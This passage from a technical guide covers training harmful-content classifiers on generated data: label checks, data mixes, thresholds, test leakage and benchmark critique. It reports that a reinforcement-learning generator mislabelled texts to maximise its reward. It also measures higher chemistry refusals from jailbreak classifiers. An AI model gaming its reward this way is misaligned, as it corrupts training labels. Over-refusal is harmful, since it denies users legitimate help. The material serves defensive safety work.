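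Suppose two moderators of the health forum each label 100 posts. The first column of the table is for a set of posts where violations are rare, and the second is for a balanced set.

| | Rare violations | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say violation | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first says violation | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says violation | 5 | 5 |
| Both say harmless | 85 | 45 |
| Agreement (p₀) | 90% | 90% |
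| Agreement expected by chance (pₑ) | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The moderators agree on 90 posts in both cases. But when violations are rare, most of those are posts that anyone would call harmless, and the moderators agree on only 5 of the 15 posts that at least one of them flagged. This makes it hard to compare kappas from sets with different shares of violations.

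In Zhang and colleagues' check, pairs of human annotators had an average kappa of 0.41, while the six-judge labels had a kappa of 0.73 with the human majority. The majority label from three people is steadier than any one person's labels and therefore easier to agree with, so the higher kappa doesn't mean that the models were better than people at the task.

### Google's expert loop

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google uses a model's labels to decide which real ads experts should see. Its example is clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads.

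1. A language model with a written description of clickbait labels a large number of ads.
2. The system clusters the ads labelled clickbait and the ads labelled harmless separately.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one, the system finds pairs of ads that lie close together but have different labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, pairs that cover more of the space come first.
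5. The system splits the expert labels at random, using one part to fine-tune the model and the other to test it.
6. The improved model labels the ads again, and the process repeats until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

When two very similar ads have different labels, at least one of the labels is likely to be wrong or debatable, because such ads usually deserve the same label. If both labels are right, the pair shows the model where the boundary lies.

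Krause and Chang tested the loop on an easier and a harder task with two small models. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The loop used about 400 expert-labelled ads for training on the easier task and 250 on the harder one. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
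| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model: crowd labels → expert loop | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model: crowd labels → expert loop | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55–65%. The smaller one performed about as well as before, but with a tiny fraction of the labels. It may have been too small to learn a subtle distinction from a few hundred examples. Neither model came close to the level of agreement between experts.

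The reduction in these experiments is 250-fold to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models in production, for which the post gives no detailed results.

The gain can't be credited to the choice of ads alone, because the loop's data also had expert labels and a higher share of violations, about 40% compared with about 5% in the crowd data. A set of 400 randomly chosen ads with expert labels would have shown how much the selection added, though it would have contained few violations. The test ads also came from the loop's confusable pairs, which favours a model trained on such pairs over one trained on ordinary traffic. The results therefore don't show how either model would do on the millions of easy ads.

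Krause and Chang say that expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, though the larger model still improved on the harder task, where kappa was 0.78. If a developer's own experts agree much less than that, a few hundred of their labels may be too noisy to beat a large set of cheaper ones, and the developer should clarify the policy before buying more labels.

The loop can't find a kind of violation when the first model misses all violations of that kind. If the model labels every "garden supplies" advert and all its neighbours as harmless, the harmless and violation labels don't overlap there, so the experts never see those adverts. Finding the violations among them would require random checks or generated examples of that disguise.

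### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Human labels | Errors it tends to miss | What happens to disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARRED's debate | None for training | Misreadings that the generator and judges share | The generator rewrites the text, and the system discards it after repeated failures |
| HaloGuard's gates | None as routine, some in pilots and reviews | Misreadings of the constitution, and faults in disguised texts | The pipeline rejects or rewrites the text and keeps a record |
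| Six-model vote | 1,200 ratings, only to check the result | Disputed cases | Four votes make a text hateful, and anything less makes it non-hateful |
| ShieldGemma's selection | 45,000 ratings | Violations that selection left out | The majority of three raters decides |
| Centre labelling | About 60 labels, plus 120 spot checks | Texts that differ from the centre of their cluster | One label applies to the cluster, so disagreement never appears |
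| Google's expert loop | About 400 to 650 ads per task, rated by pairs of experts | Violations far from anything the model flagged | Experts' agreement sets the target for the model |

The schemes start from different material, so a developer can combine them. Suppose the health forum has 10,000 generated posts and can pay for 600 human labels. Two models that did not write the posts could check all of them. If at least one model rejects the intended label for 1,500 posts, people could label 300 of those, taken from many clusters. This is similar to Google's loop, with the intended label as one of the two conflicting labels.

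The other 300 labels should go to a random sample of the accepted posts, half labelled as violations and half as harmless. Only these labels can reveal errors the models share. If 6 of the 150 accepted violations are actually harmless, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 8%. An error rate of 30% would show that the checking models are misapplying the rule, and the developer should fix the models' instructions before generating anything else.

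Human labels can also be wrong or reflect a different policy. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with public benchmarks and concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. They judged the cases by their own constitution, which permits a request for a joke about men, for example, so some of these "mislabels" are differences in policy.

When two qualified people disagree about a post, a third vote gives it a label but doesn't explain the disagreement. One of them may have made a mistake, which a second reading will fix. If both have read the post carefully, the policy is probably unclear. A rule against selling prescription drugs, for example, might not mention swapping them. The developer can then amend the rule and relabel every post it affects. Throwing out disputed posts is easier, but it removes examples where the classifier most needs them.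 DT-Guard keeps such cases under a third label, "borderline", which at least preserves them for a later decision.

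## Training the classifier on generated data

Once the texts have passed their checks, the developer must choose a model to train, the mix of training data, the order in which to present it, and the score above which the classifier flags a text. Few projects have tested these choices one at a time, so current practice rests largely on a handful of experiments.

### The base model

Developers usually make a classifier by fine-tuning a model that already has general training on text. Sharma and colleagues compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, using the same data and settings. The first had only the general training, the second had also been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the third had further training to help with any request. The version with only general training made the best classifier for both prompts and replies.

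They think a chatbot's training gives it a safety policy of its own, which interferes with learning a new one. For example, a chat model may have learned to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while this constitution covers only chemical weapons. Most policies will differ from a chat model's in some way, so a model with only general training seems the better default, though the evidence is one experiment with one model and one policy.

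The classifier can either answer a written question about the text, with the probability of the answer "harmful" as its score, or use an extra layer that turns its internal state into a score. Answering in words worked better for Sharma and colleagues, especially on prompts. They still used the extra layer for replies because it can easily update the score after every token while the chatbot is writing. The models in *HaloGuard 1.0* answer in words, choosing from 75 labels that each combine a verdict with a category.

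The evidence on whether larger classifiers work better is mixed. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, and the larger ones consistently caught more attacks. Ilin and colleagues found that a small model matched one with 7 billion parameters, but they trained both at the same learning rate, which may have suited the small one better. Detecting jailbreaks that disguise a request may also require a more capable model than detecting ordinary toxic prompts.

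In *JurEE not Judges*, Nasrabadi (2024) argues for encoders, the family of models that includes BERT. An encoder uses the words on both sides of each word, while a chat model only uses the words before it. Nasrabadi trained a set of small encoders for a bank's chatbot, each for a different kind of risk, so that developers could choose the ones they needed. An encoder works best on a complete text, so it suits prompts better than replies that the classifier has to check as they appear.

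Trying two model sizes is practical. Training on HaloGuard's 1.2 million examples with two H100 chips took 8 hours for the smaller model and 31 hours for the larger.

### Probes

A probe uses the chatbot itself as the base model. As the chatbot processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, h. A linear probe turns one such list into a score,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and training only has to find the weights w and the constant b. If h has 4,096 numbers, that is 4,097 values, compared with 800 million parameters in the smaller HaloGuard. The chatbot itself doesn't change, and it has to compute h anyway.

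Sharma and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that data generated from a constitution could train both probes and separate classifiers. Anthropic's two-stage system, described at the start, now uses a probe to screen all traffic. The published savings are for the whole system, so they don't show how a probe trained on generated text compares with one trained on real examples.

A probe only works with the chatbot it was fitted to, because another model's layers produce different activations. A developer who changes chatbots can run the same labelled texts through the new one and fit a new probe without paying for more labels. A different model usually wrote the harmful replies, so the probe may learn what the chatbot's activations look like when it processes another model's phrasing, which could differ from when it writes a harmful reply itself.

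### How much generated text to add

Ilin and colleagues added between 100,000 and 1 million generated prompts to their original training data. The million-prompt set was half safe and half unsafe, and four-fifths of its prompts were new rather than paraphrases. The table shows the small classifier's F1 on three public test sets.

| Generated prompts added | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | WildGuard |
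|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 | 0.492 | 0.829 |
| 100,000 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.776 |
| 200,000 | 0.650 | 0.581 | 0.813 |
| 500,000 | 0.661 | 0.560 | 0.796 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.647 | 0.554 | 0.855 |

Adding more generated data did not reliably improve the classifier. On ToxicChat, the score rose with the first 100,000 generated examples, then lost about a third of that gain as the next 900,000 were added. On WildGuard, the score was higher than with no generated data only when the full million were used. Each result appears to come from a single run, so some of the variation is probably chance. Scores rose steadily on a fourth set, HarmBench, but it contains only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

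Filtering the generated prompts helped much more than adding to them. Ilin and colleagues embedded the prompts generated from ToxicChat and kept only those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to at least one real validation example. Training on the filtered set raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77. The filter makes the training data more like the test data, so the gain might be smaller on other traffic. But a developer with a few hundred labelled examples from their own users would want the training data to resemble those examples, and the filter takes little compute.

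Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, trained on subsets of their data and found that larger ones made the classifier substantially better at catching jailbreaks. Transforming the texts in more ways, such as translating them or adding known jailbreak wrappers, generally helped too, even in an experiment that used only a quarter of the training text. So larger datasets probably help partly because they are more varied, and a developer whose generator has started producing repetitive texts should expect little improvement from another 100,000.

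Mixing in real text doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work well on unfamiliar text. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) trained a classifier for a related task, sorting documents into categories such as credentials, medical records and safe files. GPT-4 wrote about 59% of the 78,358 training examples, and the rest came from public sources. The classifier scored 95.0% on a synthetic test and 93.8% on 500 documents from public datasets, which looks like very good transfer.

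However, 400 of those 500 documents came from the same kinds of sources as the training data. The other 100 were medical transcriptions from a dataset Dobrovolskyi had kept out of training. The classifier got 82 of them right, while the same model before fine-tuning got all 100. The classifier put the other 18 in the category for personal information, which is defensible for a medical record, but training had clearly moved a category boundary that was already in the right place. Only a test on a source not used in training can reveal this, and comparing the result with the model before fine-tuning takes almost no extra work.

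### How much of the data should be harmless

Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch more harmful ones, because developers set the threshold to limit false alarms. Suppose the developer of a chemistry classifier will accept false alarms on 5% of harmless texts. If 95% of harmless texts score below 0.3, the threshold can be 0.3. A classifier trained on little harmless chemistry will give some of it high scores. If the threshold then has to rise to 0.8 to stay within the 5% limit, the classifier will miss every harmful text that scores between 0.3 and 0.8.

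Sharma and colleagues measured this effect by training a classifier without the examples from the harmless part of their constitution. They kept the pool of ordinary harmless queries and replies, so the classifier still had plenty of harmless text. Including the constitution's harmless examples improved robustness, the share of attacks caught at a fixed limit on false alarms, by over 40%.

They then divided those examples into three groups (harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, and crimes unrelated to chemistry) and removed one group at a time.

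Removing any group made both classifiers worse, especially the one that checks replies. No group was the most important for both. Harmless chemistry matters because it is closest to the forbidden content. The unrelated crimes probably matter because a classifier trained without them could learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

HaloGuard's developers divide harmless text according to the false alarms it is meant to prevent.

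| Kind of text | Share of corpus | False alarms it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 35.0% | None |
| Harmless, near a boundary | 47.9% | Safe prompts that share a subject and vocabulary with a forbidden request, such as a defender's question about malware |
| Ordinary harmless | 17.2% | Everyday prompts far from any boundary, flagged for an aggressive tone, odd formatting or an innocent use of a word like "kill" |

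The counterfactual twins belong to the second kind. The third covers subjects such as cooking, programming and schoolwork, but the developers steer it towards phrases that also occur in harmful prompts. It also includes innocent role-play, which a guard could misclassify as a jailbreak.

The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Training a guard on more recipes and homework won't help stop it flagging a question about the history of chemical weapons, and training it on more questions about chemical weapons won't help stop it flagging an angry complaint about a late parcel.

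The percentages are much less certain. The developers planned a 30/40/30 mix for an English-only version, but the English part of the released corpus is about 45/47/8. They did not compare guards trained on different mixes. The mix also doesn't fully explain false-positive rates. The Arabic-script and Southeast Asian data have almost the same proportions, yet the smaller guard's false-positive rate is nearly three times as high for the Southeast Asian languages.

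### One training stage or two

A developer with both real and generated text can mix the two for training or train in stages. Cheng and colleagues tested both approaches with IBM's health-advice classifier. Their public test set has 402 texts, 241 of which give health advice. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in their table.

| Training data or model | Accuracy | Advice caught (of 241) | False alarms (of 161) |
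|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 81.3% | 196 | 30 |
| Synthetic only | 82.1% | 184 | 15 |
| Real and synthetic mixed | 80.6% | 184 | 21 |
| First stage only | 75.6% | 174 | 31 |
| Two stages | 85.3% | 205 | 23 |
| Two stages, seeds swapped | 81.3% | 199 | 33 |
| GPT-4o, no training | 81.6% | 225 | 58 |
| Llama-3-70B, no training | 81.3% | 199 | 33 |

The first stage combines two real health datasets with generated texts unrelated to health. Cheng and colleagues reason that most of the text a deployed classifier receives is irrelevant, so it should learn to ignore such text first. The second stage uses only texts generated from seeds that gave health advice. Many of those texts gave no advice themselves, so the classifier has to make many difficult distinctions between health information and health advice at this stage.

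Two-stage training beat simple mixing by 19 texts and GPT-4o by 15 texts. Cheng and colleagues report that the advantage over GPT-4o is significant at 90% confidence, a weaker standard than the usual 95%. The gap between two-stage training and training on synthetic data alone is only 13 texts.

The control result is also doubtful. To show that the order matters, the team swapped the seeds, using texts generated from advice in the first stage and from non-advice in the second. The row for this experiment is identical to the row for Llama-3-70B in all four published measures. Two models could make the same number of each kind of error by chance, but a copying mistake seems more likely. Until someone repeats the experiment, the evidence that the original order is better is very weak.

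The ranking changed on 5,000 texts from IBM's production traffic. The classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.70% after only the first stage, compared with 2.86% after both stages. (The rates for synthetic and real data alone, given earlier, were 2.46% and 3.88%.) About 93% of these texts were unrelated to health, and the first stage prepares the classifier for such texts. In the public test, 60% of the texts give health advice.

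The false-positive rate doesn't measure how much advice a classifier misses. The published figures imply that the first-stage classifier missed 3 of the 8 texts that gave health advice and raised 35 false alarms, while the two-stage classifier missed none and raised 143. Health advice made up 23% of the first stage's data and 38% of the second's, so it isn't surprising that the two-stage classifier flagged more texts. But 8 texts are too few to show which version is better at catching advice.

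### Letting failures guide the next round

A trained classifier's mistakes can also determine what the generator writes next. Ilin and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Train the small classifier and calculate its loss on each training text. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the text's label.
2. Discard the 20% of texts with the highest loss, which are likely to be outliers or errors. From the rest, keep those with a loss above the average.
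3. Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter generator on these hard texts, and have it write 10,000 new ones.
4. Train the classifier further on the new texts.

In another version, the generator learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the classifier's loss on what it writes.

Unlike choosing seeds by uncertainty, this method uses the label. Uncertainty sampling passes over the "garden supplies" posts because the classifier scores them at 0.02. But if someone has labelled one as a violation, its loss is 3.9, compared with 0.69 for a post scored at 0.5, which makes it one of the classifier's worst failures. However, the method can only find failures in labelled text. Step 2 might also discard the post, because a real blind spot and a wrong label both produce a very high loss.

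The results on ToxicChat were disappointing. The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds.

| Training | F1 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With texts from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| With a second round of reinforcement learning | 0.470 | 0.694 |

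In the second row, F1 fell while the area under the curve rose. The classifier had become better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its old threshold no longer suited the new scores. A new threshold might have recovered the lost F1. On the other three test sets, F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.035. After the second round of reinforcement learning, however, the classifier ranked prompts less accurately than it had at the start.

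Ilin and colleagues read the generated texts and found that the generator wrote unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. One of its "safe" prompts asked for a way to manipulate people. Mislabelling maximises the generator's reward. If the classifier gives an obviously harmful text a 1% chance of being safe, and the text is labelled "safe", the generator gets a reward of 4.6. A correctly labelled borderline text gets about 0.69. The classifier then trains on the false labels.

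Giving the reward only when an independent judge confirms the label should remove most of the incentive. Sharma and colleagues recommend a similar check for model-generated attacks, confirming that each one gets a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. Such attacks improved their prototype, but the researchers warn that poor ones can make a classifier worse. A developer who wants to try failure-driven generation could start with one round of ordinary fine-tuning, check the labels and reset the threshold before deciding whether a second round is worthwhile.

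### From a score to a decision

A classifier's score is rarely the real probability that a text is a violation. Training data may be 35% harmful, while on the health forum only 1 post in 200 breaks the policy. If the score is accurate for the training mix, and generated texts of each class resemble real ones, the developer can correct it:

real odds = score odds × [r / (1 − r)] / [t / (1 − t)],

where r is the share of violations in real traffic, t is their share in the training data, and the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). With r at 0.005 and t at 0.35, the correction multiplies the odds by 0.0093. A post that scores 0.9 has odds of 9, which fall to 0.084, so the chance that it is a violation is only 7.7%. Its score would have to reach 0.991 before a violation became more likely than not.

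Generated texts never match real ones perfectly, so it is safer to set the threshold by counting errors on real text. Sharma and colleagues had one threshold for prompts and another for replies. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives:

- at most 0.5% extra on WildChat conversations of several turns
- at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries
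- at most 5% extra on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The training data combined artificial attacks with real texts from WildChat. This approach is practical for most developers because they can easily find real harmless text but not real attacks.

Replies need a different rule if the classifier checks them as the chatbot writes. The system stops the reply as soon as any token's score passes the threshold, and a low score later can't undo that. Training should therefore reward the classifier for keeping the highest score so far low on harmless replies. But training on the maximum alone is unstable, since only one token in each reply affects the update. Sharma and colleagues therefore train on

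(1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far,

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, the system stopped 117 (1.17%) too late, after harmful information had already appeared.

A single threshold is seldom right for every category, because missing a threat of suicide does far more harm than missing an off-topic question. HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each of its 75 labels, and Nasrabadi lets the user set one for each risk. Each extra threshold needs its own test examples. With 20 harmless texts in a category, one false alarm gives a measured false-alarm rate of 5%, so a developer with little data should group similar categories.

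Results on real traffic should also be broken down by subject. The 0.38-point rise in refusals mentioned earlier was measured on 5,000 production conversations on all subjects. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of 1,000 WildChat queries about chemistry, even though WildChat was one of the sources used to set the thresholds. Chemistry is a small part of a general chatbot's traffic, so the overall figure greatly understates the rise in refusals for people who ask about it.

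## Testing the classifier

If a developer holds back some of the generated texts as a test set, the classifier's score on them will often be too high, because whatever the generator left out is missing from both the training set and the test set. For example, if the generator never wrote an advert that disguised injections as "garden supplies", the test won't show whether the classifier can catch one. If the generator applied the rule on selling drugs too narrowly, the classifier learns the narrow reading and the test labels count it as correct. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the generator's phrasing, which helps on the test set but not on posts by real users.

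### Synthetic and human tests compared

Mazza and Levi measured the difference by testing their BARRED classifiers on two sets for each task, one of 114 to 124 synthetic texts and one of 112 to 200 texts that people had collected and labelled. The synthetic sets were better than most because the team generated them separately from the training data, with different seeds and dimensions, and a person checked every text. Shared seeds and wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap.

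Each cell shows a fine-tuned model's accuracy on the human test, then on the synthetic one.

| Task | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen, 14 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Employee locations | 0.87, 0.98 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.80, 0.95 |
| Agents' plans | 0.93, 0.98 | 0.92, 0.98 | 0.87, 0.91 |
| Health advice | 0.89, 0.99 | 0.85, 0.98 | 0.79, 0.95 |

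The synthetic score is higher in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The three exceptions are all on repeated messages, where the differences are small enough to be due to chance. On health advice, the larger Qwen model got 2% of the synthetic texts wrong and 15% of the human ones, so a developer with only the synthetic result would greatly underestimate the error rate on human texts.

The synthetic tests for health advice and employee locations also seem to have been easier, which would raise scores even without training on similar text. Mazza and Levi tested seven models that had not trained on the generated data. On health advice, these models averaged 13 points higher on the synthetic test, the same gap as for the fine-tuned models. The gaps were also nearly equal on employee locations. On the plans, however, the seven models averaged 8 points lower on the synthetic test while the fine-tuned models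 averaged 5 points higher, so fine-tuning probably taught those models something specific to generated plans.

The two kinds of test also rank some models differently. GPT-5-mini, which wrote the training data and presumably the synthetic tests, came fifth of the seven on the human health test and third on the synthetic one. Its accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.94, the largest gain of any model on that task. On plans, GPT-4.1-mini beat Glider, a small general-purpose evaluation model, by 18 points on the human test but lost to it by 5 points on the synthetic one. (Five points is only about six plans, so Glider's lead could be chance, but a developer choosing by that test would still have picked the worse model.)

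Synthetic tests do detect large effects. Checking labels by debate beat not checking them by 27 points on human-written texts and by 34 on synthetic ones. A synthetic test is therefore good enough to show whether a new version of a classifier is broken, and it can cover violations too rare to collect. It is a poor basis for choosing between two models that perform similarly or for predicting an error rate.

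### Building a test set from real text

The developer should take the test posts out of the pool before generation begins, and preferably before anyone clusters the pool or picks seeds. Once a post has been used as a seed, the training data contains variations of it, so it can no longer be used as an independent test. The developer should then remove near-copies of the test posts from the rest of the pool. At least two people should label each test post using the written policy, without seeing the classifier's score or each other's labels.

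Violations are rare, so a random test set contains too few of them, as does a random training set. The remedy is to label more posts from the parts of the pool where violations are likely, then weight the results so that each part counts in proportion to its share of the pool.

Suppose an older guard marks 4,000 of the forum's posts as suspicious. The developer labels 500 of these and 1,500 of the rest.

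| | Suspicious posts | All other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the pool | 4,000 | 196,000 |
| Posts labelled | 500 | 1,500 |
| Posts that each labelled post represents | 8 | 130.7 |
| Violations among the labelled posts | 100 | 2 |
| Violations that the new classifier catches | 90 | 0 |
| Harmless posts that it flags | 40 | 3 |

Without weights, the classifier seems to catch 90 of 102 violations. But each of the two violations it missed in the right-hand column represents about 131 posts. The weighted recall is

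(90 × 8) / (100 × 8 + 2 × 130.7) = 68%.

| Measure | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 68% |
| False-positive rate | 2.3% | 0.36% |
| Precision | 68% | 50% |

The unweighted figures overstate both the share of violations caught and the share of harmless posts flagged, because violations that look suspicious are easier to catch and harmless posts that look suspicious are more likely to be flagged by mistake. The weighted recall is still very uncertain. If the classifier had caught one of those two missed posts, the estimate would be 80% instead of 68%. Leaving out the posts that the older guard classified as harmless would give a misleading recall of 90%. A developer can get a firmer figure by labelling more of these posts, perhaps starting with those that scored just below the older guard's threshold.

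A new product has no traffic to test on, so its developer can take harmless texts from public conversations between people and chatbots, and ask people to write violations in their own words. The developer should replace this test set with real traffic as soon as there is some.

### Keeping related texts together

Some developers will also want a synthetic test set. How they divide the generated texts between training and testing then matters a great deal, because most of the texts closely resemble others.

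*HaloGuard 1.0* puts everything that descends from one idea in the same part of the split: the base prompt, its harmless twin, all the disguised and reworded versions, and every translation. The software assigns each family using a calculation that always gives the same answer, so anyone with the same data can reproduce the split. Of the 1.26 million records, 97.5% went to training, 1.7% to evaluation during development and 0.8% to the final test.

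Suppose instead that the health forum's developer assigns each text separately, with an 80% chance of it going into training. The post "Spare painkillers, message me for prices" is paired with one asking where to report such a message. Misspelled, reworded and Spanish versions of both bring the family to ten texts. If one of them is in the test set, the chance that none of the other nine is in training is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The classifier can then label the Spanish and misspelled versions correctly just by memorising that the spare-painkiller posts with "message me" were violations and those with "report" were permitted. It could still miss a real user's advert for injections.

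Leakage can also lower a score. If a pair is split so that the harmful post is in the training set and its harmless twin is in the test set, a classifier that has memorised the topic will wrongly flag the twin. In both cases the result depends on memory of a topic, although the pair was meant to test whether the classifier can judge intent.

Searching for matching text afterwards won't catch this, since a Spanish translation or a Base64 version shares almost no words with the original. The pipeline has to give each family an identifier when it writes the first text.

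Even HaloGuard's rule leaves some similarity between the training and test sets. A subcategory has about 430 records on average, so several families about choosing an accelerant could end up in the training set and another in the test set. Holding out whole subcategories would be a harder test and would better measure how the classifier handles a violation that nobody listed.

Other projects split their data by person or by technique. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who were trying to break the system and had no exchanges in the training data. Splitting by person makes sense because an attacker tends to reuse the same tricks. Sharma and colleagues split by technique, collecting 5,681 attacks built from methods that were not in the training data.

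Their classifier that checks replies did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Holding out attacks makes the prompts new to the prompt classifier, but it doesn't guarantee that the reply classifier will see unfamiliar replies. The researchers also think that these attacks made the chatbot write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

If developers keep making decisions based on a test set's results, the test set can leak even when none of its texts enter the training data. HaloGuard's developers measured every major version on PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark in 17 languages, and changed their training mix in response. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a separate classifier and chose the weights that worked best on the test attacks. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably inflated the result only slightly. The usual solution is to keep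 a final test set that nobody uses until development has finished.

### Public benchmarks

Public benchmarks avoid most of the problems of a developer's own test because other people wrote and labelled them. Their weakness is that the labels follow someone else's policy.

*ShieldGemma* (2024) shows how hard it is to compare internal and external scores. Its internal test came from the same mostly synthetic collection as its training data, so the test was more familiar to the classifier than ordinary traffic. It was also harder, because the developers had selected examples that a model was uncertain about. The table gives F1 scores.

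| Model | Internal prompts | Internal replies | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.825 | 0.743 | 0.812 | 0.704 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.828 | 0.753 | 0.821 | 0.694 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | 0.830 | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.729 |
| GPT-4 | 0.810 | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.683 |
| WildGuard | 0.779 | 0.656 | 0.721 | 0.708 |

The ShieldGemma paper acknowledges that its internal comparison by type of harm was unfair to GPT-4, which had not been trained on similar data. Yet the largest ShieldGemma model's lead over GPT-4 was smaller on the internal prompts (2 points) than on OpenAI's test (10 points). The external comparison favours models that output a probability, because the paper reports their F1 at the best possible threshold for each test. Models that output only a verdict had no such adjustment.

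ShieldGemma did worse on later benchmarks. In HaloGuard's 2026 comparison, the 27-billion-parameter version has the same scores on those two external tests but only 54.3 on WildGuardTest, a set that includes many disguised requests. Its average over seven benchmarks is 70.

HaloGuard's developers report an average F1 of 90.9 for their smaller model, against 87.0 for the best competing open guard. The smaller model's false-positive rate is 4.3% and its false-negative rate is 9.5%. HaloGuard's style examples included training texts from four of the benchmarks, but not their test texts.

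| Benchmark | Source of HaloGuard's style examples? | HaloGuard, 0.8 billion parameters | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 83.7 | 81.0 |
| Aegis | Yes | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Yes | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ToxicChat | Yes | 83.5 | 75.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | No | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | No | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | Yes | 95.9 | 88.9 |

HaloGuard's largest leads, on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, are on benchmarks whose style it had imitated. This is legitimate, and HaloGuard did worse than several competitors on Aegis despite the same advantage. But some of its lead may reflect familiarity with these datasets, and that part would not carry over to a company's own users. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench do little to distinguish the best guards, since most of them score close to 100.

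The paper gives conflicting error rates for the larger model. One table lists a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a false-negative rate of 7.7%, while another lists 3.5% and 9.6%. The paper also says in one passage that the extra size reduces false negatives and in another that it reduces false positives, so a developer can't tell which improvement to expect.

False alarms were much more common in the multilingual test mentioned earlier, where the smaller HaloGuard flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts but missed only 0.3% of harmful ones. This test is probably PolyGuardPrompts, although the paper describes it as an internal test that happens to give the same average F1. Weighting the results for each language group by the number of PolyGuardPrompts languages in that group reproduces the published averages. PolyGuardPrompts is built largely from WildGuard's data, which also supplied nearly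 a third of HaloGuard's style examples, yet the developers call it independent of their English sources. The smaller HaloGuard's English false-positive rate is 4% or 22% depending on the test, perhaps because the multilingual test used a lower threshold.

### Who decides that a benchmark is wrong

HaloGuard's developers claim that most of the harmful prompts their guard seemed to miss were harmless but mislabelled. In the review of 1,420 disagreements described earlier, they decided the benchmark's label was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Correcting those labels reduces the smaller model's false-negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raises its F1 from 90.9 to 95.3.

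Some of the corrections are hard to dispute, such as relabelling "Write a plan for world domination", which one benchmark counts as harmful, as harmless. Others depend on the policy. The reviewers marked a Spanish query about how to "stalk" someone's Facebook photo as harmless because looking at public photos is legal, but a platform with a rule against harassment might reasonably disagree.

The paper doesn't report who the reviewers were, whether they were people or models, how often two of them agreed, or whether they knew the guard's verdict. Disputes were settled using HaloGuard's constitution, which was also used to generate the guard's training data, so a guard that has learned it well will look better. This is a fair way to measure whether the guard follows its policy, but it doesn't show that the benchmark contains mistakes.

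Reviewing only the disagreements creates a larger problem. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful, 100 of which are really harmless, and another 1,000 correctly labelled harmless. The guard fails to flag 95 of the prompts labelled harmful and flags 43 of the harmless ones. Reviewers find that 73 of those 95 prompts (77%) were mislabelled. They never look at the other 27 mislabelled prompts, because the guard flagged them and so agreed with the benchmark.

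| | Original labels | Disagreements corrected | All labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 95/1,000 = 9.5% | 22/927 = 2.4% | 22/900 = 2.4% |
| False-positive rate | 43/1,000 = 4.3% | 43/1,073 = 4.0% | 70/1,100 = 6.4% |

Correcting every label reveals 27 more false alarms, which raises the false-positive rate instead of lowering it. The method as a whole favours the guard, although HaloGuard's developers call their corrected scores conservative. They are right that leaving some disagreements unreviewed and counting unresolved cases as errors is conservative. Comparing the corrected 95.3 with competitors' uncorrected scores is also unfair, because the competitors' "misses" may include many of the same mislabelled prompts.

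A better review would take a random sample of all the benchmark's prompts, including those where the guard's verdict matches the benchmark's label. Two people who haven't seen either would label the sample, and every guard in the comparison would get a new score based on the corrected labels.

### From benchmark scores to real traffic

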